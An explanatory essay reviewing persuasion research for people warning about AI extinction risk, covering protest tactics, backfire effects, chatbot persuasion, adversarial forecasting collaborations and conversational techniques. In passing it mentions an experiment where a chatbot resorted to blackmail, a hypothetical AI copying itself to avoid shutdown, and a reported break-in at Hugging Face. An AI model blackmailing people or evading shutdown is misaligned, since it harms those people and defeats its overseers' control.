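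These samples are small. With 89 students divided among three authors, each group had about 30 people, enough to detect only a large difference reliably. The stereotypes may also have changed since 2013, or differ between causes. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes later work by Burrows and colleagues in which stereotypes of activists varied, and some were favourable. If listeners already have a stereotype of the AI "doomer", campaigners could benefit from not fitting it, but it isn't clear that most people do.

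Protest tactics raise a similar problem. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People identified less with a cause when its protesters did something highly disruptive or harmful to others.

A radical group may nevertheless help moderate groups in the same movement, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. In experiments on the climate and animal rights movements, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group. The moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison, and people identified with it more. Both sets of results can be right, because a protest can reduce sympathy for the protesters while increasing it for a more moderate group.

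Later evidence roughly agrees, though the effect is not dependable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests with and without a radical wing. In one experiment, with 485 participants, the articles were about cuts to sustainable catering at a British university, and the radical wing increased support for the moderates. In the other, with 455 participants, the protests were against fracking in the United States, and the radical wing only reduced support for the radicals. In a real case, Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after the blockade linked greater awareness of the group to more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation, within two weeks. The surveys had no control group, so it is hard to be sure that the blockade was the cause.

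For AI, this might mean that Stop AI's arrests make PauseAI look sensible. That could happen only if the public can tell the two groups apart, and many people have probably heard of neither. Violence is a much greater risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" without distinguishing between factions.

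Campaigners also disagree about hostile language. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants them to call people who build superintelligence evil, because he thinks moral stigma was essential to movements such as abolitionism. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that stories about enemies make it harder for AI companies, governments and their critics to reach agreements that would reduce the danger. One reader replied that nobody will believe you are worried about extinction if you can't call the people risking it your enemies. Another thought such language drives away the AI researchers whose minds most need changing.

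The last reply fits what Minson and Monin found about moral reproach, although they studied meat-eaters. As a possible compromise, several participants in these arguments favour condemning the act but not the person's character. "You are taking a terrible risk with other people's lives" is not gentle, but the listener can respond by stopping.

### Speaking to conservative and religious audiences

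Feinberg and Willer have also studied **moral reframing**, in which a speaker argues for a position from the audience's values instead of the speaker's own. American campaigners usually describe pollution as harm to people and nature, which appeals more to liberals. When Feinberg and Willer described it as filth and contamination, appealing to conservatives' stronger concern for purity, the gap between the two groups' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

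Miller tried something similar in a 2025 talk on AI at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. He began with extinction but spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived, because he finds many people strangely unconcerned about dying out. He said superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He called it a false god and compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate.

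Miller thought the talk went well, judging by the questions, the conversations afterwards and the interest from conservative media. But people who hated it had less reason to tell him. Researchers could randomly assign some conservatives to hear Miller's arguments and others to hear a standard warning, then compare their views. They should test liberals too, since anyone can watch the talk online and the comparison with immigrants could easily put liberals off.

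A reader asked Miller whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the wish to improve or replace human nature with technology, or was only talking as if he did. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and now called himself agnostic. He had no objection to modest genetic selection, but he objected to contempt for religion and to the idea that machines should replace people. By that account, he meant part of what he said in the talk. A speaker who argues from values he doesn't hold runs the same risk as the researcher with the wasteful house, because someone may ask whether he holds them.

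Finding speakers who already share the audience's values is safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, gathered support for a declaration on AI policy from Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank. If group identity causes much of the irritation, a conservative should find the warning easier to accept from Bannon. The coalition shows that people with very different politics will sign the same document, but not whether their followers changed their minds.

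### Paying online creators

Some campaigners now pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to an April 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

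Other groups are training and funding creators. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time concerned AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. One Frame fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora, who might otherwise hear little from Californian safety researchers.

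These numbers measure reach, most of which came from the creators' existing audiences. They don't show how many viewers watched to the end, believed the warning or did anything about it. The pursuit of views also tempts creators to choose alarming titles. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A sceptic who clicks on "murder" and finds a laboratory test may feel cheated even if the detail is accurate.

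Sponsored creators don't always share the sponsor's fears. Hank Green, the best-known face of SciShow, told the newspaper that he takes all points of view seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Viewers might trust him more because he is clearly not a campaigner, or less once they learn that ControlAI paid. ControlAI could test this by showing similar groups of viewers the same video with a paid host, an unpaid host or one of its own staff, and asking them a week later what they think of the risk.

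## Do arguments change sceptics' minds?

A sceptic will sooner or later ask for the argument behind a warning about AI, no matter who gives it. Some campaigners hesitate to give one because they have heard that evidence only hardens people's views. Researchers call this the backfire effect, but one of the two political scientists who made it famous now considers it extremely rare.

### The backfire effect

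Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, had students read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some with a correction. The best-known result concerned the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. According to Mother Jones' *Backfire effect* (2008), 34% of conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims believed that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons. Among conservatives who also read about an official report that Iraq had no such weapons, 64% believed it had them. A press report on Nyhan's website gives similar figures for the claim that tax cuts raise government revenue, which 35% of conservatives believed without the refutation and 67% with it.

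Nyhan and Reifler thought that people who read an unwelcome correction try to think of reasons it must be wrong, and that if they try hard enough, they end up with more arguments for their original belief than they started with. Listeners experiencing reactance also get angry and argue back, but they are responding to pressure on their freedom rather than to the information itself.

Journalists soon treated the result as a general law about human stubbornness. But Nyhan (2021) writes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that he and Reifler had seen the effect in only two of five experiments, all with undergraduates at one university. Liberals who read a correction about stem cell research, for example, did not become more convinced of the false claim.

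Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing divisive ones on which people should be most likely to hold to their views. No correction reliably backfired. Poynter (2016) described an early version of the work in which only the Iraq correction, out of 36, backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections made beliefs significantly more accurate on 83% of the issues among conservatives, 85% among liberals and 96% among moderates.

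The effects of corrections often fade. Nyhan gives the example of the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. After Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the country, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. People may also accept a fact but interpret it to fit their existing opinion, for instance by changing whom they blame.

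A speaker therefore has little reason to fear that a plain fact about AI will make a sceptic more sceptical. But the fact may not persuade the sceptic either. Unlike the question of whether Iraq had weapons, the question of whether AI will cause human extinction has no documented answer. A sceptic can accept everything the speaker says about the break-in at Hugging Face and still reject the forecast. These experiments also tested short, neutral corrections, so they don't show that a speaker can lecture or frighten people without a backlash. In the 63-country climate experiment, a gloomy message reduced support for climate policies among people who doubted the problem.

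### Arguing with a chatbot

People who believe in conspiracy theories are thought to be even harder to persuade than partisans. Psychologists have suggested that such beliefs meet emotional needs, or that believers treat evidence against the conspiracy as part of it. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues tested this by having believers discuss their theories with an AI chatbot, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up study, describes the resulting drop in belief as substantial and durable.

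The chatbot's evidence seems to have mattered more than who supplied it. A chatbot has no party or home town, so a believer has less reason to suspect it of belonging to the other side. The follow-up study tested whether this explained the chatbot's success, and found that belief also fell when participants thought the AI was a person.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* leaves some room for doubt. It reports that people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who thought they were debating a human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37% higher, with an interval from 3% to 83%. But the researchers asked people what they thought their opponent was only after the debate, so some may have decided it was an AI because they agreed with it.

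These results suggest that a speaker should find out why a particular sceptic doubts the risk and answer that reason. A prepared speech about how AIs acquire dangerous goals does not answer someone who thinks that climate change will kill us first. Few speakers can supply as many facts as a chatbot, however. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots arguing about politics persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

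The comparison with conspiracy theories is also unfair to sceptics of AI risk, who may be right. A researcher could have one chatbot try to persuade sceptics that AI is dangerous and another try to persuade worried people that it isn't. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, the experiment would measure how persuasive chatbots are without providing evidence about AI risk.

### Arguments about AI risk

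In 2024, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked with Nathan Young to test arguments for AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the result "small and scrappy". Across four polls, they asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or take away most of its power. Each person then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and answered the first question again.

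The arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list the group had compiled with some counterarguments below each one. It included the familiar argument that highly capable AIs with goals incompatible with human welfare will end up controlling the future.

Grace and Young first showed people both the arguments and the counterarguments, and far more people lowered their estimates than raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

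| What people read | Raised their estimate | Did not change it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with counterarguments (40 people) | 18% | 30% | 53% |
| An argument alone (about 500 people) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The arguments barely changed people's estimates. In the larger poll, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with a starting average of 24% across the polls, although half the people gave 11% or less. Even the direction of the change is uncertain, because about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and a gap that large would turn up about one time in 15 if each move were a coin toss.

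The evidence that the counterarguments had an effect looks stronger. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about once in 80 times. But Grace and Young compared one poll with another instead of randomly dividing the same group, and 40 people is a very small sample.

One of the eleven texts was a dummy, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but containing only an argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Asking an audience whether a talk was convincing therefore tells a speaker very little about whether it changed their minds.

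The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst. One reader of the post had a good explanation: the text said experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but people's average estimate before reading anything was 24%. Somebody who starts at 24% and trusts experts ought to lower their estimate. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most, while arguments about AIs as a new and hostile kind of agent did less well. About 45 people read each text, so the ranking is uncertain.

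### Should a speaker mention the objections?

A message is two-sided if the speaker mentions objections to their own case, and refutational if they also answer them. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled many earlier experiments and found that refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, which left out the objections. Messages that included objections without answers were generally less persuasive than one-sided ones, except in advertising.

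That pattern would explain why the counterarguments in Grace and Young's first poll weakened the arguments so much, since nobody answered them. Another reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. The reader admitted that this might reverse the result again, but hoped the replies would cancel the effect of just seeing that an objection exists, so that people could judge the argument itself. Nobody appears to have run this test. It would need at least three randomly assigned groups, who read the argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies.

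A reply need not claim total victory. Take the objection that people could always switch a dangerous AI off. A speaker might say:

> You may think we could just unplug it. With today's systems we usually can, and I hope that stays true. I worry about a system that predicts we might unplug it and copies itself somewhere else first. I don't know how likely that is, but I'd like somebody to test for it before the system is released.

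Speakers should answer objections that their listeners already hold. In the Rethink Priorities survey, for example, far more people said that other problems mattered more than said that humans would keep control. Answering an objection that nobody in the room had thought of may give the audience a new reason to doubt.

Leaving out counterarguments also raises a question of honesty. If counterarguments lower people's estimates because they are good, then people who read them have a more accurate view of the subject than people who didn't. If a speaker leaves them out to keep estimates high, listeners who agree will stop agreeing the first time they talk to someone like Philip Ball.

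### The Harvard audience

Nate Soares's talk at Harvard in March 2026 comes closer to a refutational message, because he could reply to each of Greg Kestin's objections. One objection was that chatbots learn from human writing, so they might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI.

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds like a much larger change than the six-point rise in the average. The median is the answer of the person in the middle. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only from the middle of one range to the middle of another, in this case from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times.

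Those who knew least beforehand moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all about the subject.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

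An obvious explanation is that newcomers were hearing most of the arguments for the first time, while experts had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares add that experts may have learned more from the objections. The downward trend among experts comes entirely from two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

People didn't report how much they had heard "before today" until after the event. Those whom Soares had just impressed might have concluded that they had known very little before, which would produce some of the same pattern. People also answered the risk questions shortly after an hour in a room with a speaker who wanted a high number. The survey was anonymous, but some may still have felt that a higher answer was the polite one. Without a control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, nobody can tell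 how much of the change came from the arguments.

The event is consistent with O'Keefe's finding but doesn't confirm it, because the Harvard audience was very different from Grace and Young's respondents. The audience had chosen the subject, listened for an hour instead of reading a paragraph, and could ask questions. Few were sceptics, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

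Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. A critic could find it worrying that an hour with one speaker made newcomers surer of their answer to a question on which specialists disagree.

### Do informed people worry more?

If ignorance causes scepticism, specialists who learn about AI safety should become more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this idea some support. In a survey of AI experts, many who were highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and the experts who knew least were the least concerned about catastrophe.

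But people who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so their concern could come before their knowledge. At Harvard, people who had heard a great deal about the subject did not start with higher estimates than the others. A better test is to give well-informed sceptics plenty of time with people who disagree and see who changes their mind.

### Four months, then eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*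 that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

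Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people took part in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, and all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a good deal about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

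For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, in one-to-one video calls where each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant. This arrangement favoured the worried side, if either.

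Hardly anyone adopted the other group's view. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, but the worried group's final figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

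Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate very well. At the end, each participant summarised the other side's best arguments, and the summaries closely matched what that side had written for itself. Some participants still felt that their opponents had missed the point. Moderators stepped in a few times when discussion became combative, and three of the worried participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

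### What they still disagreed about

The two groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, at some time before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
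| When will AI replace humans as the main force deciding the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics expected very capable AI this century and gave a disaster within the next thousand years nearly the same chance as the worried group did. The two groups differed mostly about speed. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would probably respond to the danger in time. The worried group started from a different precedent, the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

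They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Worried participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see something happen. A reader of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes machine learning researchers as similarly doubtful that abstract arguments can establish such strong conclusions without more direct data. Improving the wording of a theoretical argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks this way.

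Participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But answering it would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

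Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how little a good crux might move a sceptic. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

If a sceptic expected to end up more worried on average, she should be more worried already. For the same reason, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should expect at most a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1% or above. Small expected changes are therefore partly a result of arithmetic and don't prove that a sceptic is closed-minded. A surprising event could still change her estimate a lot.

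The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is at least the kind of evidence these sceptics asked for, since it was a real event and not a thought experiment. It doesn't settle the crux, because breaking into another company's systems is different from copying oneself and evading shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would show whether the incident changed their minds more than eight weeks of argument did.

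Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though it could be conformity. A campaigner might therefore change more superforecasters' minds by persuading one whom the others respect than by arguing with all of them.

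### Why so little movement?

Karger and colleagues suspect that people in the earlier tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point to people who strongly believed in AI risk, who made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and who overestimated how worried other people would be. Bias may therefore help explain why people accept a warning as well as why they reject one, though this doesn't make the sceptics right.

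Personality may also play a part. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics answered emails promptly and met deadlines more often than the worried group, which may mean they were more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Both ideas are hunches, because each group had only eleven people.

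In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents don't often change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had tried such collaboration reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said the matter was too complicated for a simple answer. Many gained a better idea of when each theory holds.

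Sceptics can want action without accepting a worried person's estimate of the risk. One in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. Those two may not be typical, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% might reasonably object to an expensive treaty. But a campaigner who wants safety tests or incident reports could ask sceptics whether they already support those measures before spending 80 hours debating the probability of catastrophe.

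## How should one talk with someone who dismisses the risk?

Researchers have tested three ways of talking to people who disagree: deep canvassing, motivational interviewing and conversational receptiveness. The trials below were about immigrants, transgender people, vaccines and political disputes, so applying their results to the risk of human extinction from AI takes some guesswork.

### Deep canvassing

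An ordinary canvasser knocks on a door, gives some reasons and leaves. In deep canvassing, the canvasser and the voter talk for longer and exchange personal experiences, and the canvasser doesn't criticise anything the voter says.

Research on the method began with a 2014 article in *Science* claiming that a short conversation could lastingly change people's opinions of gay marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tried to repeat the work and found problems with it. The article's first author admitted falsifying some details, and the journal retracted it, as Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment in South Florida, on prejudice against transgender people. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice by 0.16 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least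 three months.

Those canvassers did several things at once, so nobody could tell which of them mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested this with conversations about immigrants living in the United States illegally. The full conversation went like this:

1. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks of a policy and what the voter sees on each side of it.
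2. They tell each other about immigrants they have known.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when somebody showed the voter compassion when the voter really needed it.
4. The canvasser asks questions that let the voter work out what these stories imply.
5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains why he or she supports the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

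A randomly chosen third of the voters got this version. Another third got the same conversation without the stories, and the rest had a one-minute chat about something else. Two further experiments used stories about transgender people.

| Conversation | Average length | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants: stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
| Immigrants: arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 (could easily be zero) |
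| Transgender people: personal stories, a video and arguments | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people: a video and arguments | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people: personal stories and arguments, by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

The effect on attitudes to immigrants lasted about four and a half months, through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly attacked them. The conversations with stories were twice as long as those without, so the extra time could have helped. Kalla and Broockman doubt this because the longer of the two doorstep conversations about transgender people worked no better than the shorter one.

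An effect of 0.08 is about two points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Put another way, the average share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, so a campaign would have to reach about 25 people to gain one more strong supporter of a typical policy. Kalla and Broockman don't give a cost per conversation. If a canvasser costs $30 an hour and reaches two people an hour, each conversation costs $15 and each new strong supporter costs $375, excluding training.

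Canvassers' arguments failed on their own, which seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments, in which facts reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The results may differ because the chatbot answered each believer's own reasons, while the canvassers gave everyone much the same talking points.

The method may not suit every subject. An earlier attempt to canvass on abortion with personal stories failed, and Kalla and Broockman call it an open question whether the approach would work for climate change, where people have fewer stories to tell. Extinction is harder still, because nobody has experienced it. But voters may not need stories of their own. The video worked without them, and *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports evidence for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about someone else's experience.

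Two friends could at least talk about warnings they once believed or ignored, or about how one of them came to worry about AI. These stories would work differently from the ones about immigrants, in which remembering compassion they received gives voters a reason to show it. Remembering a false alarm could make a listener more sceptical.

### Motivational interviewing

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing to help people with drink and drug problems. It is meant for people who have mixed feelings about changing. The counsellor tries to draw out a person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them.

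Arnaud Gagneur, a paediatrician in Quebec, adapted it for parents who are unsure about vaccinating a newborn. Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues (2018), in *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques*, list five skills. A counsellor using them might:

- ask an open question, such as "What do you think about vaccines?"
- affirm something good, such as "You've obviously thought hard about this"
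- reflect what the mother said, such as "So the number of injections bothers you"
- summarise her reasons on both sides
- give information or advice only after asking whether she wants it

In one study, research assistants talked to mothers for about 20 minutes, a day or two after the birth. At seven months, 75.9% of these mothers' babies had received all their recommended vaccines, compared with 68.6% of babies whose mothers had not been approached. The gap shrinks from 7.3 percentage points to 5.7 if the first group includes mothers who agreed to the conversation but never had it.

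The researchers did not assign mothers at random, and the mothers who agreed to talk may have been keener on vaccines from the start. If so, the babies of mothers who refused should have had lower vaccination rates than the comparison group. Their rates were not lower, although this group included only 167 babies.

A larger study in four Quebec hospitals, *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019), found that the share of parents who would "certainly" vaccinate rose from 78% to 90% after the conversation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study surveyed only parents who had the conversation, and they may have wanted to please the person who had just spent 20 minutes at the bedside. The plan for the full trial, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, also included a randomised comparison of vaccination rates at age three,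 which would be a much better test.

*A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (Verger, Cogordan and colleagues, 2023) reports a French trial that randomly assigned 733 mothers to receive either a leaflet or a conversation of 10 to 30 minutes with a trained midwife. The conversation lowered scores on a 100-point scale of vaccine hesitancy by 5.8 points more than the leaflet did, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Among the most hesitant mothers, the difference was 9.9 points.

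Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues questioned the same mothers again about seven months later for *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers* (2026). Hesitancy scores were 8.4 points below their starting level in the interview group and 4.1 points below it in the leaflet group. After adjusting for the mothers' circumstances and for who had dropped out, the researchers estimated the difference between the groups at 10.1 points. The unadjusted difference of 4.3 points is easier to trust, because only 407 mothers answered and the larger figure depends on a statistical model of why the others didn't. The researchers did not measure vaccination itself, which is compulsory for French children who go to nursery or school.

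Quebec has since put counsellors in its maternity wards. In *Increasing immunization coverage by strengthening the decision-making process of parents*, Gagneur and Auger give a budget of about 2.5 million Canadian dollars a year for the first phase, in hospitals with a total of 45,000 births a year. That is roughly $55 per newborn, and somewhat more per conversation if some parents declined. If the 5.7-point gain is real, getting one more baby fully vaccinated by seven months takes counselling for about 18 families, at a cost of roughly $1,000.

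The interview takes practice. The French midwives took five and a half hours of online lessons and a two-and-a-half-day workshop, then spent a month on trial conversations with feedback from a specialist. Someone who has only read a list of the five skills will probably do worse.

It also depends on the listener facing a decision and being unsure about it. A new mother must soon decide whether to vaccinate, and she may have mixed feelings. A friend who finds the idea of extinction from AI silly has nothing to decide and may have no doubts to explore. Parents also generally expect hospital staff to know about vaccines, while few people regard a worried friend as an authority on AI. The questions and the habit of asking permission probably transfer best.

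### Conversational receptiveness

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues define receptiveness as using language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They built an algorithm that recognises it from a person's words.

A handout from Northwestern University turns research on receptiveness into advice. It recommends acknowledging the other person ("I understand that...") and hedging ("perhaps", "sometimes"), and using fewer negations and fewer explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". For example, a speaker might want to say:

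> No, that doesn't follow. Those other predictions weren't about AI, because AI can act on its own.

A more receptive version makes the same point:

> I understand that you've heard a lot of these predictions and they came to nothing. I think AI might be different, since it can sometimes act on its own.

Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively drew fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In an experiment, people who followed a "receptiveness recipe" came across as better partners for future work, and readers rated their messages as more persuasive.

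Those ratings don't show that anybody's opinion changed. In Katja Grace and Nathan Young's polls about AI risk, people rated an irrelevant argument about music among the most compelling. In another experiment, on disagreements about COVID-19 vaccines, people trained in receptiveness were about as persuasive as people told to be as persuasive as possible, and their partners were more interested in hearing their views on other subjects. So there is better evidence that receptiveness keeps a conversation going than that it persuades the listener, and little evidence about what listeners believe months later.

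Saying "I think you're saying" takes no longer than saying "you're wrong", and the speaker doesn't have to feel patient to do it. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* explains that the aim is to change what people say, not what they feel. People judge their own receptiveness badly. In a study of government executives, colleagues thought better of those whom their partners and the algorithm rated as receptive, but the executives' ratings of themselves didn't predict what colleagues thought of them, so someone who wants to know how they come across should ask a friend.

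Nate Soares would probably dislike this hedging, since he thinks speakers who sound embarrassed make the danger seem like something to be embarrassed about. A speaker can follow both kinds of advice by hedging about how likely the danger is while saying plainly what it is. "I think AI could kill everyone, though I may be wrong" does this, while "some people have concerns about certain longer-term outcomes" is vague about both the danger and its likelihood.

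### A conversation that goes badly

Ruth worries about AI and her friend Colin doesn't. He sees a headline on her phone and says, "Not the killer robots again."

Ruth tells Colin it isn't funny. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize, she says, and he doesn't think a 10% chance of everyone dying is unreasonable, so what does Colin know that Hinton doesn't? Colin says people have been predicting the end of the world for as long as he can remember.

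"That's just denial," says Ruth. "If you'd read anything about this, you'd be terrified. You've got children. You have to write to your MP."

Colin says he'll get right on it, and goes to find another drink.

Ruth is showing what Gagneur and Auger call the "righting reflex", the urge to fix somebody else's mistake. Their list of its symptoms includes playing the expert, warning about risks, making people feel guilty, informing them without permission and telling them how to behave. Ruth does all five in under a minute. "You have to" is also the kind of wording that provokes reactance.

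She understandably finds it hard to let the matter drop, because she thinks that she and Colin's children may die. But Colin raised a good objection, that earlier predictions failed, and she replied with a diagnosis he can't disprove. Her argument was an appeal to experts, the kind that did worst in Grace and Young's polls. She also never found out what annoys him.

### The same conversation, done better

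The trials tested whole conversations, so the evidence for any single sentence below is indirect.

When Colin complains about killer robots, Ruth says, "I do worry about that, as it happens. Do you mind if we talk about it for a few minutes?" She is asking permission, as Gagneur's counsellors do before they give information. The question has to be real, so she must be ready to put the phone away if Colin says no. He says she can have five minutes.

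"What annoys you about it?" she asks Colin. Deep canvassers also begin by asking for the other person's view. She needs his answer to address his reasons, as the chatbots did. Colin says that the people who build these things are the ones telling everybody they're deadly, and that they say "10%" as if they'd measured it.

Ruth uses reflective listening, putting Colin's view in her own words so that he can correct her: "So they make money from it, and the number sounds made up." He adds that his dad filled the garage with tinned food before the millennium bug, and the family was still eating it at Easter.

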